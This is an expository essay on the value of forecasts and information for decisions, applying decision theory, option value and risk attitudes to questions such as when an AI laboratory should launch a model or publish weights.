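In both cases, the average cost of not knowing the future is ½L times the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. So the difference in what two forecasters' forecasts are worth to the average user is ½L times the difference in their Brier scores. A forecaster who correctly says 53% when others say 50% improves the score by only 0.0009, which is worth $45 per $100,000, as before.

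The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that every proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, corresponds to some way of weighting the thresholds. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe. The logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. With that weighting, the average value of a small edge is d²/(2p(1 − p)) per dollar at stake, which is also the formula for Kelly growth.

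Few people are average users, however, and the value of a forecast can depend heavily on the user's threshold. Richardson looked at forecasts, five days ahead, of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day. The forecasts came from a single run of the European Centre's model in the winter of 2001–02, and gave only a yes or a no. Users with a threshold of about 30% got up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts, while those with thresholds below 20% or above 60% got none. The centre also made probability forecasts by running its model many times from slightly different starting points. These were useful to a much wider range of people because each could act at their own threshold.

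The contrast is greater for rare events. About 2% of days had more than 20 mm of rain. Probability forecasts of such days had a Brier skill score of 0.06, so users with evenly spread thresholds would on average get 6% of the benefit of perfect forecasts. But the users with the most suitable thresholds got about 60%.

Real thresholds also seem to be mostly low. Richardson cites studies that put them at 3% for drying raisins, 2–5% for orchard owners, 1–12% for deciding how much fuel to load on aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. We would expect low thresholds whenever a precaution costs little compared with the loss it prevents.

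Forecasts can become more useful to such users while the Brier score hardly changes. In Richardson's idealised calculations, running the weather model more than 30 to 50 times barely improved the score. But when the event was rare and most users had low thresholds, several hundred runs could still benefit them. An AI laboratory considering a cheap safeguard against an enormous loss is also a low-threshold user, so a forecaster's average score is a poor guide to what the laboratory would gain from her forecasts.

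### Why the first small amount may be worth nothing

The mayor with one set of barriers gets no benefit from the first ten points of forecasting skill, and then every further point is worth $500. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that something similar happens in many other decisions. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the theorem and extend it. It has two main conditions:

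- As the amount of information increases from zero, the probability of seeing each possible result changes smoothly.
- When someone has almost no information, the best choice is almost the same as it would be with none, whatever the information shows.

If both conditions hold, the marginal value of information starts at zero, so a tiny amount is worth almost nothing even in proportion to its size. If a larger amount is worth something, the value must at some point rise faster than the amount. Most goods work the opposite way, since a second loaf of bread is usually worth less than the first.

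So people should rarely buy small amounts of information. Suppose the hydrologist charges the mayor $200 for each point her measurements will move the probability. Five points cost $1,000 and are worth nothing, and 15 points cost $3,000 and are worth $2,500. But 20 points cost $4,000 and are worth $5,000. The mayor should buy either the full 20 points or none. Radner and Stiglitz also concluded that people would tend to specialise in producing information.

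This depends partly on how one measures the amount of information. Chade and Schlee show that relabelling the units changes nothing, because the cost has to be relabelled as well. But how the cost of information grows does matter. If evidence consists of independent observations at a fixed price each, moving a forecast twice as far takes about four times as many observations. The first few observations therefore move the forecast a lot for their price, which breaks the theorem's first condition. In economic models of consumers who pay to learn about a product's quality in this way, even a small amount of information is worth buying.

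The theorem can also fail when the decision-maker starts exactly at the threshold. The second condition doesn't hold there, because even slight evidence leads her to a completely different action. Chade and Schlee give an example in which someone is indifferent between all the available options and the value of information rises in proportion to its amount from the start. The table above shows the same thing for a mayor who starts at 30%.

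Another exception is evidence that is rare but conclusive. Suppose the hydrologist has a 1% chance of finding out for certain whether the river will flood, and otherwise learns nothing. A perfect forecast is worth $14,000 to the mayor who starts at 20%, so a 1% chance of one is worth $140. It improves her forecast's Brier score by 0.0016 on average, which is less than the 0.0025 improvement from the five-point forecast that is worth nothing to her.

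*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition that depends only on the evidence. If the condition holds, the first small amount of evidence has zero marginal value for every decision-maker, whatever their aims. If it doesn't, then under general assumptions the first small amount has positive marginal value for at least one decision.

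Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, considers a person who can choose the kind of evidence as well as the amount. The amount is how far the evidence moves her probabilities on average, measured, for example, by the average squared shift. If she chooses the evidence that best suits her decision, even the first small amount has positive marginal value, and there are no increasing returns. If she gets the least useful evidence of a given amount, the first small amounts are worthless for almost any starting probabilities.

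The mayor's five-point forecast has an average squared shift of 0.0025. Suppose the hydrologist instead offers a test that gives an alarming result one time in 17. An alarm would raise the probability of a flood from 20% to 40%, and no alarm would lower it to 18.75%. The average squared shift is again 0.0025, so the test improves the Brier score by the same amount. But after an alarm the mayor would buy the barriers and expect to save $10,000, so the test is worth a seventeenth of that to her, about $590. People with one decision to make should therefore look for evidence that could change their minds, even if it probably won't, rather than for a forecaster with slightly better scores.

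Chade and Schlee call the theorem's conditions strong and note that it holds only for certain kinds of evidence. They still think increasing returns are hard to rule out in general. In one of their examples, the first observation is worth something, but the value of further observations keeps rising.

### Choices that come in degrees

The mayor who protects houses one at a time also makes only one decision, which is how many houses to protect this spring. She gets $125 from the five-point forecast because she can adjust that number slightly. A finely adjustable choice is equivalent to many small yes-or-no choices with different thresholds, so she gets the forecast's average value from a single decision.

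In a 1970 paper on decision analysis, Howard described a game in which a laboratory will toss a new coin ten million times and a player has to guess the share of heads. The player receives $2,500, minus $1 million times the square of the error. A guess that is off by one percentage point costs the player $100, and one that is off by five points reduces the payment to zero.

If the player's initial knowledge of the coin is equivalent to having seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, the best guess is 50%, with an expected loss of $2,475, so the game is barely worth playing. One practice toss moves the best guess to about 50.5% or 49.5%. This half-point shift is worth about $24.50 because the player can change the guess by exactly that much. Howard set the price of practice at $500 plus $4 per toss and calculated that the player should buy 149 tosses, at which point another toss is worth about $4, the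 same as its price.

Rice (1974), in *The Economics of Decision Making*, a Stanford doctoral thesis that Howard supervised, generalised this to decisions with many adjustable parts and many unknowns. For someone who is indifferent to risk and whose losses grow with the square of their errors, the value of any evidence depends only on how far it is likely to move the best estimates of the unknowns. This makes the value much easier to work out, because nobody has to list every possible result of a study before deciding whether to pay for it. Rice found that this also holds approximately for other adjustable decisions, if losses near the best choice have roughly this shape.

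Small updates always help with choices of this kind, but only a little, because the gain depends on the square of the shift. If $10 billion is at stake and the choice is as adjustable as the mayor's houses, a three-point shift is worth $4.5 million. In a yes-or-no choice with the same stakes, it is worth between nothing and $150 million, depending on how close p is to t.

Many real decisions offer a few options rather than two or a continuous range. A laboratory might be able to release a model to everyone, to a few trusted users or to nobody. Extra options can make a small forecasting edge useful if the threshold for choosing one of them is close to the starting probability. Suppose the mayor could also rent a low barrier for $8,000 that would prevent $40,000 of the damage. The threshold for renting it is 20%, the same as her starting probability. The five-point forecast, which was worth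 nothing when she could only buy the full barriers or nothing, is now worth $1,000.

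## When is it worth waiting for a better forecast before an irreversible step?

The mayor with the flood barriers had to decide this spring, but a laboratory that wants to publish a model's weights can usually wait a few months and run more tests. If it publishes now, it can no longer use the results of those tests to decide whether to publish. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

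It arises only under certain conditions. The OECD, in its guidance on cost–benefit analysis, names uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

### A launch that can wait

Suppose a launch gains 100 units if the model is safe and loses 300 if it isn't, and the laboratory puts the risk at 20%. The expected value of launching is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 units. The threshold is a 25% risk, where the expected gain and loss cancel out. The laboratory can't undo a launch, but it can wait for a test first. Waiting reduces the payoff by 10 units, whether or not the laboratory launches afterwards.

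| Test | Risk after the test | Value of the test | Value after the cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts the risk by 5 points | 15% or 25% | 0 | −10 |
| Shifts the risk by 10 points | 10% or 30% | 10 | 0 |
| Perfect | 0% or 100% | 60 | 50 |

The five-point test is worthless because even a bad result only raises the estimated risk to the threshold. After a bad result from the ten-point test, the laboratory would expect to lose 20 by launching, so it holds back and gets nothing. After a good result, it launches and expects to gain 60. The average is 30, 10 more than it expects from launching now, which is just enough to make up for the delay.

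A perfect test saves the laboratory 300 whenever the launch would have failed. If the test costs 10, waiting for it is better than launching now when the risk of failure is above one in 30, or 3.3%. A laboratory that could get a perfect test should therefore launch immediately only if it expects to gain at least about 87. If it had to choose now or never, any positive expected value would be enough.

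Two papers established this higher bar. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that people will develop natural areas more cautiously if they allow for what they may learn later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. A laboratory that launches because its average payoff of 20 is above zero makes this mistake if a good enough test is available.

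Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment made the idea standard for companies. According to the summary in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a company should generally require more than a positive net present value before it commits, because the ability to wait is an asset.

Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that the two traditions measure slightly different things. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's option value is the value of learning, given that one waits, which is 60 for the perfect test. Dixit and Pindyck's is the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which is 50 for the same test.

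Waiting has less of an advantage if the laboratory can undo the launch. If it could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble and lose only 30, launching now would be worth 74, against 70 for waiting for the perfect test. A laboratory can get some of this benefit by first offering the model on its own servers, where it can still shut off access, and publishing the weights later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* describes a similar choice for companies adopting AI, which can deploy it fully, wait, or pay a limited sum for a pilot and use what they learn to make the larger decision later.

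### Better prospects of learning don't always favour caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that expecting better information is a reason to commit less today in two kinds of decision. In an all-or-nothing choice, if waiting is right when the coming evidence is poor, it is still right when the evidence is better. When a planner can pave over farmland a little at a time, the more the planner expects to learn, the less land it is best to pave now.

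But the rule fails for a person who divides her wealth between spending now and saving for two later periods. Her spending is irreversible. Suppose she will learn how well her investments will do before her next decision. She then has a reason to save more, because she can use the information on whatever she saves. The information will also help her invest better and leave her better off later, which is a reason to spend more now. With logarithmic utility the two effects cancel exactly. If she is more risk-averse than that, she spends more now than she would without the information. For example, suppose her investment will either halve or double, and she is twice as risk-averse as someone with logarithmic utility. She saves 67.9% of her wealth if she expects no information and 67.6% if she expects to know the result in advance.

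A company that must order machines now and hire workers later is another exception. If workers can easily replace machines, the company orders fewer machines when it expects better information about prices. If they can't, it may order more.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the cautious result holds more widely than economists had thought, though it can fail for people who strongly prefer steady consumption over time. Publishing a model's weights is close to Epstein's all-or-nothing case, where better prospects of learning never weaken the case for waiting. Ordering data centres is more like the company's choice of machines, so the general rule gives less guidance there.

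### Do huge stakes rescue a small edge?

The five-point test would still be worth nothing if the gain and the loss in the launch example were both a million times larger. So high stakes alone, which people often cite to defend small forecasting edges in advanced AI, don't make an edge valuable.

Higher stakes can justify waiting for a test if its result could change the decision. A seven-point test is worth 4, which doesn't justify a delay that loses 10. If the gain and loss were three times as large and the delay still lost 10, the test would be worth 12 and the laboratory should wait. But much of what a delay loses is usually the benefit of launching, which also grows with the stakes. If the delay then lost 30, waiting would again be a mistake.

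Moving the threshold can change a test's value more than raising the stakes does. If the launch would lose 400 instead of 300, the threshold would fall to 20%, the laboratory's starting estimate, and the five-point test would be worth 12.5.

Evidence also has to arrive in time. If a laboratory will launch in three months whatever happens, a test that takes six months can't help with that decision, however much is at stake.

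A better argument for waiting is that a study might change the decision, even if the chance is small. Suppose a study has one chance in 1,000 of proving that the launch would fail, and otherwise reveals almost nothing. If a failed launch would lose $300 billion, the study is worth about $300 million.

A forecasting project that is unlikely to change a decision can still be worth far more than it costs when the stakes are large. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, if the spending works. At the same rate, cutting the risk by one in a million is worth $10 per person, or about $3.4 billion for the population of the United States. Suppose a $5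 million forecasting project has a one in 1,000 chance of changing a decision, and the change would cut everyone's risk of death by one in 1,000. The expected reduction in risk is one in a million, so the project would be worth nearly 700 times its cost.

People are poor at estimating such small chances. If the project's chance of changing the decision is really one in a million, it is worth only $3.4 million and should not go ahead. It is hard to distinguish that chance from one in 1,000 by looking at past projects, because even at one in 1,000, a set of 100 similar projects would all fail to change anything about 90% of the time. A funder who compares many such projects will also tend to pick those with the most inflated estimates. And a study may wrongly stop a good launch or wrongly reassure people about a bad one. If these mistakes are as likely as the successes, much or all of the expected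 benefit disappears.

The argument is stronger when someone can split the chance that a test changes a laboratory's plans into steps with a track record, because a funder can then check each figure. If half of all tests finish in time, one in ten of those gives an alarming result, and one in ten alarming results changes a laboratory's plans, the chance is one in 200.

### How fast should society adopt AI?

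Economists have modelled how quickly to adopt AI when it might turn out to be disastrous. Their answers depend heavily on how people learn about the danger.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a case in which people learn simply by waiting. The new technology grows faster than the old one and can spread to every sector of the economy, but there may be a disaster, after which some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. In the paper's example, that probability starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the probability has fallen to about 8%.

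The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. More promising technology warrants a longer delay in this case because the damage grows with its abilities, and a short wait gives up little compared with the long future benefits. Private companies adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

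In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) considers the case where people discover harms only by using AI. Wider use in the first of two periods makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second. Suppose each period brings the gain of 100 or the loss of 300 from the launch example, and both periods count equally. If society can withdraw the AI when it proves harmful, it should adopt it fully at any risk up to 40%, above the one-period threshold of 25%, because it gains another 100 in the second period if the AI proves harmless.

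If society can't withdraw the technology, full adoption is best only up to a risk of about 14%. At 20%, society should start with about two-thirds of possible uses. Between 25% and 29%, some use is still worthwhile for the information it provides, even though the expected result in the first period alone is a loss.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a regulator faces a company that may know more than the regulator and may not care enough about harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast the technology can expand and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. A company's choice to go slower than the cap does no harm, because it preserves the chance to stop if bad news arrives.

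In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, and finds that they should accept a high risk to get it. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without it, and 1,400 years if it goes well. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%.

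When waiting is possible, the best moment balances safety progress against the people who die in the meantime. If *m₀* is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m₁* the rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, Bostrom's formula says to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

With an initial risk of 20%, this gives the following results.

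| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

A small forecasting edge always has some value in this model because the launch date can be adjusted. Suppose safety work halves the risk every year, and people estimate the initial risk at 20% when 23% would be more accurate. They will launch about ten weeks too early, which lowers each person's life expectancy by roughly half a year out of about 1,265 years. Across eight billion people, that is a loss of about four billion years of life, so the argument that huge stakes make a small edge valuable holds here. But a wrong estimate of how fast safety work reduces risk can shift the estimated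 best date by years.

The choice of values matters even more. Bostrom counts only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive would replace the ordinary death rate with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance were 0.1% and the risk from AI halved every year, the best wait would be about seven years instead of 2.6. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that, with realistic aversion to risk, a planner acting for society would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. Making forecasts a few points more accurate is unlikely to settle a disagreement between people who would accept almost no risk and people who would accept up to 97%.

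Bostrom also adds safety tests to his model. The initial risk is one of seven values from 1% to 99%, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Developers can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one with these tests, but they can identify very dangerous systems. The tests still improve the expected result a little, because developers can launch soon after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the ability quickly and then be ready to pause before full deployment, when they can test the real system.

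*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below roughly 1% and to delay AI development by no more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. In the paper's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further protection. At the assumed productivity, making it safe enough would take at least 17 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. The regulator has 30 months, so it can meet both goals only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed.

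Gan proposes doing safety research first and then developing AI at the original pace, using the laboratory's growing supply of chips. This policy needs somewhat more than that minimum productivity. At the lowest productivity for which it works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. For this regulator, evidence about whether safety research works would be more useful than a slightly better estimate of the overall danger.

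### Waiting can be irreversible too

In the launch example, the laboratory could still launch on the same terms after the test. In reality, it might lose that chance. Suppose a less careful rival might launch first, with a 40% risk of failure. Counting gains and losses for everyone, the rival's launch would have an expected value of −60. Waiting for a perfect test is then worthwhile only if the chance that the rival launches first is below about 36%. The ten-point test was only just worth the delay before, so it isn't worth waiting for if there is any chance of that.

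Competition helps explain why developers hurry when, according to option theory, they should wait. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the AI race between the United States and China as a contest to move first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that if the market is large enough, companies race even when reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. In such a race, better evidence of danger may not slow anyone down unless it also changes what competitors do.

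Some losses from waiting are permanent no matter who launches first. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, some of whom a successful superintelligence might have saved. A pause can also become permanent without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, each new generation of leaders may put off the launch again. Pausing too early may also make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more.

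Bostrom sees less danger in a leading developer pausing while its lead lasts than in an international ban, because the developer's pause ends when a competitor catches up. A ban gives more time to learn, but it may be harder to end.

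## Do the rules for repeated bets apply to a choice made once?

The expected value of a launch is an average over possible results, but the laboratory will get only one of them. The usual reason for acting on the average anyway is that doing so gives better results in the long run.

In *On expected utility part 1*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tests this reason on a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves ten lives on average. Someone who gambles 500 times, with a fresh draw each time, has a 99.3% chance of saving more lives than by always saving the one, but someone who gambles only once has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

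Repetition doesn't always help either. Suppose the gamble pays off only if seven particular digits of pi are all odd, which has a chance of about 0.8%, and nobody ever learns the result. Someone could choose the gamble a million times and never save anyone, because the digits are the same every time. Carlsmith thinks careers have both problems, because people can change career only a few times and may not find out for decades whether their work made any difference.

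### Peirce's two packs of cards

In 1878, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce imagined a man who must draw one card from one of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and one black, and the other has 25 black cards and one red. A red card brings him eternal happiness and a black card everlasting misery. He should obviously draw from the mostly red pack, but Peirce found it hard to explain why. He took a probability to be the share of cases in which a kind of reasoning turns out right over a long series, and this man draws only once.

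Peirce added that a lifetime of choices is also finite, so it differs from the single draw only in degree. His solution was that a logical person must care about an unlimited community as much as about himself, because the choices of all its members make up the long series.

Putnam, in *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, finds this impossible to believe. Someone threatened with torture picks the red pack to avoid it, and isn't thinking of the community. If long-run success were the only reason to follow probabilities, people would have less and less reason to follow them as they approached death. Putnam concludes that we ought to act on probabilities even in a single case, but says he can't explain why.

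Peirce's solution also fails when one choice decides what happens to the whole community. If a launch killed everyone, nobody would be left whose better luck could make up for the loss.

### Samuelson's colleague

Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), describes offering some colleagues over lunch a bet to win $200 or lose $100 on a coin toss. One of them refused because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but offered to take 100 such bets. His expected gain over 100 tosses would be $5,000, and he would lose money only if he won fewer than 34 of them, which has a chance of about one in 2,300.

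Samuelson thought this was a mistake. He proved that people who maximise expected utility, and who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they could reach during the series, must also refuse the series. The proof works backwards. After 99 tosses, whatever the colleague has won or lost, he would rather not make the hundredth, so 99 tosses are better than 100. For the same reason, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none.

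More tosses make a loss less likely but increase the largest possible loss, here to $10,000. Samuelson suggested that the colleague should have asked for 100 tosses, each risking $1 to win $2. Similarly, an insurance company reduces risk by dividing it among more owners. Insuring more ships with the same owners increases the largest possible loss.

The theorem's condition is very demanding, though. Someone who refuses the bet values the next $200 less than the last $100. If that were true at every level of wealth, further gains would lose their value so fast that he would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $200 or winning a billion dollars. Hardly anyone is that cautious. Samuelson warned in a footnote that someone who would take the single bet if he were richer might accept a long series.

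The colleague's own explanation can make his choices consistent. Suppose he counts each dollar below his present wealth four times as heavily as each dollar above it. One toss is then worth 100 − 200 = −100 to him, and two are worth −50, but three are worth +37.5. He should refuse one or two tosses and accept three, and he did tell Samuelson that he would refuse two. These choices still maximize expected utility, as long as he keeps measuring losses from his starting wealth.

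Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, gave the broadest conditions under which it makes sense to refuse one bet but accept many. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, points out that the utility functions economists normally use don't meet them. With those functions, people need more wealth to accept a longer series. Someone twice as risk-averse as a person with logarithmic utility should accept one of Samuelson's tosses if she has at least $401, and a series of 11 if she has at least $1,103. A professor would have had far more than that even in 1963, when the stakes were worth about ten times what they are now, so by this standard the colleague's mistake was to refuse the single toss.

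### What people do in experiments

Many people choose as the colleague did. In a 1992 experiment, Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky asked people about a bet with an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. Forty-three percent said they would play it once, and 63% would play it five times. Gideon Keren and Willem Wagenaar found in 1987 that people usually prefer a nearly certain prize to a larger, riskier one, but that this preference weakened when they would play repeatedly.

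Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler reported in 1999 that people often turned down a long series of good bets because they overestimated the chance of losing money overall. Many changed their minds when they saw the distribution of final results. University employees choosing retirement investments put a median of 40% into shares after seeing the range of one-year returns, and 90% after seeing the range of 30-year returns.

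Later studies broadly confirm that people take more risk when they look at several rounds together. Michael Haigh and John List found in 2005 that this effect was stronger among professional traders than among students. But Thomas Langer and Martin Weber found in 2001 that seeing the whole series makes people like some bets less. These bets resemble risky loans, which usually bring a small gain and occasionally a large loss. A laboratory that releases one powerful model after another is taking bets of this kind.

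### Expected utility without repetition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* discusses two kinds of argument for expected utility, the long-run argument and arguments from theorems about consistent preferences. The theorems apply equally to a choice made once. Frank Ramsey sketched the first such theorem in 1926, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known version in the 1940s, and Leonard Savage proved another in 1954.

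The theorems start from conditions that a reasonable person's preferences should meet. She can rank any two options, and her rankings aren't circular. If she prefers one prize to another, she also prefers a gamble offering the first to an otherwise identical gamble offering the second. If her preferences meet these conditions and a further technical one, we can assign a utility to each outcome so that she always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, while Ramsey and Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from the person's choices.

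To see how the proof works, suppose a laboratory is considering a launch. A safe launch has a utility of 1 and a disaster has a utility of 0. If the laboratory finds holding back exactly as good as launching with a 98% chance of success, holding back has a utility of 0.98. The laboratory can replace every outcome of every plan with an equally good chance of a safe launch. For example, a plan with equal chances of holding back and launching safely is as good as a 99% chance of a safe launch. The laboratory then picks the plan with the highest such chance.

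This makes the laboratory that refused any risk above 2% easier to defend. Its step would bring a benefit of 10 or a loss of 100, and at those values it should have accepted a risk of up to 9%. But its 2% limit is consistent with expected utility if the laboratory counts the loss as 490 instead of 100. The laboratory would be inconsistent only if it kept the same limit however large the benefit was. With a benefit of 20 and a loss of 490, the limit should rise to about 3.9%.

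People can therefore choose their own utilities under the theorems. But arguments from repeated bets imply that a bettor should maximise her average gain when her winnings add up, and the average logarithm of her wealth when they compound.

Even so, the theorems don't fully solve Peirce's problem. Anyone who accepts the condition about swapping prizes must already prefer a higher chance of the better prize, and Peirce wanted a reason for that preference. Putnam also doubts that people can rank every pair of options. Someone torn between a religious life and a life of pleasure may think neither is better without thinking them equally good. A laboratory weighing earlier cures against a higher risk of extinction may be in the same position.

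### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Some philosophers reject expected utility because it doesn't allow for caution about risk itself. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species equally. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, with an even chance of each. The second reserve has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

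The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows for this. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is

worst + R(p) × (best − worst),

where *p* is the chance of the better outcome and R is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p^1.5, which Pettigrew considers moderately risk-averse, an even chance of 100 species is worth only about 35.

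Buchak's theory can justify Samuelson's colleague in refusing one toss but accepting 100. With R(p) = p², a gamble is worth the average of the worse result from two independent tries. One toss is then worth −$25, and a series of 100 is worth about $4,150. The difference between one choice and many has no special importance in standard theory, but it matters in Buchak's because a long series has a more predictable result.

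Risk-weighting also changes when a laboratory should act. In the earlier example, a launch gains 100 or loses 300, so launching has a positive expected value at any risk below 25%. With R(p) = p^1.5, the threshold falls to about 17.5%, so a laboratory that estimates the risk at 20% would not launch.

Suppose the laboratory can have a free forecast that will move its estimate to 15% or 25%, and it would launch only if the estimate fell to 15%. Before it sees the forecast, that plan gives it a 42.5% chance of gaining 100, a 50% chance of nothing and a 7.5% chance of losing 300. The plan's risk-weighted value is about −5, which is worse than holding back. The laboratory should therefore refuse the forecast unless it can commit to not launching. Good's proof that free evidence never hurts on average holds only for people who maximise expected utility.

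Pettigrew applies the theory to extinction. He supposes that humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a very long, happy future and a 1 in 10 million chance of an equally long, miserable one that is as bad as the first is good. A donation that lowers the risk of extinction makes both futures more likely, in the same proportion. Under expected utility, lowering the risk by 1 in 100,000 adds about a billion happy years of life. With R(p) = p^1.5, however, the miserable future gets nearly five times as much weight as the happy one. Under this weighting, doing nothing is better than preventing extinction, and hastening it is better still. Pettigrew leaves open what to conclude, and expects many readers to reject the values he started from rather than accept this result.

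Pettigrew also argues that people who choose for others should lean towards caution. In his example, a climber leads a group of eight towards a summit and can't consult them. Five would go on, and three would turn back because of the risk of serious injury. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. If he is right, a laboratory whose launch could harm the public needs a lower threshold than its staff would choose for themselves.

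Another kind of caution applies when the evidence doesn't support any single probability. A companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule of judging each option by its lowest expected utility across the plausible probabilities. If experts put the risk of the same launch anywhere between 10% and 30%, the lowest value is −20 and the laboratory holds back. If better forecasting narrows the range to 16–24%, the lowest value is +4 and the laboratory launches, even though the middle of the range is still 20%. A forecaster can therefore be useful to someone who follows this rule without changing the best estimate.

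### Is the Kelly rule only logarithmic utility?

Over a long enough series of bets, a Kelly bettor is almost certain to end up ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction. Samuelson argued that this doesn't make the Kelly rule the best one for everyone.

In letters to Ziemba, he imagined investors who can divide their money between cash and a share that is equally likely to quadruple or to fall to a quarter of its price. Dick, who has logarithmic utility, follows the Kelly rule and puts half his money into the share. Harriet is more cautious and puts in two-ninths of hers, and she values this investment as much as a certain gain of 11%. If she copies Dick, the investment is worth no more to her than holding cash. Over ten rounds, following her own rule is worth as much to her as multiplying her money by 2.9 for certain, while following Dick's is still worth no more than holding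 cash.

Ziemba accepts that Samuelson was right in theory, and that no series of bets, however long, guarantees a good result. He defends the Kelly rule as useful in practice for people who make many bets. He quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who traced the disagreement to what each side assumes stays the same as the game gets longer. The Kelly rule never catches up with Harriet's own rule if her utility stays a fixed function of her final wealth, but it is best in the long run if her utility stays a fixed function of her rate of growth.

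The long run can also be too long to matter. Ziemba and two colleagues studied bets on unpopular lottery numbers, which can have an expected gain of 82.7 cents per dollar bet. Because the chance of a big win is so small, the Kelly stake is only $65 for every $10 million of wealth, and the bettor would have to play for millions of years to have a high chance of a large gain.

Choosing the option that will probably turn out better isn't always sound. Samuelson's 1963 paper considers people who always choose this way. They would accept a 51% chance of winning $1 with a 49% chance of losing $1,000, and refuse a 51% chance of losing $1 with a 49% chance of winning $1,000. But they would choose the second gamble over the first, because it turns out better about 74% of the time, so their preferences are circular. Kelly bettors avoid this when they compare fixed betting fractions, because they can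 rank all the fractions by growth rate.

People on rationality and effective altruism forums still argue about whether the Kelly rule is just logarithmic utility under another name. One side points out that someone with logarithmic utility should stake the Kelly fraction even on the last bet of her life, so the number of rounds doesn't matter. The other side replies that Kelly derived the logarithm from reinvesting over many rounds, without assuming anything about how the gambler values money, and that there is therefore no special reason to apply the rule to a single bet.

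The practical difference can be large. If a contract costs 62 cents and the true chance is 85%, the Kelly stake is about 60% of the bettor's capital. Someone who finds a bet like this every week has good reason to stake that much, but someone who finds only one in her lifetime has reason to do so only if her utility is logarithmic.

One proposal is to adjust the rule to the number of rounds left, so that it gradually shifts to maximising expected value by the last round. The number of rounds alone doesn't produce this shift, because a bettor who maximises her expected wealth stakes everything every time, even with a thousand rounds to go. Her best stakes start to resemble Kelly's if there is a limit to how much money she can use. She then has reason to protect her capital while many rounds remain, and to take bigger risks if she is far behind near the end.

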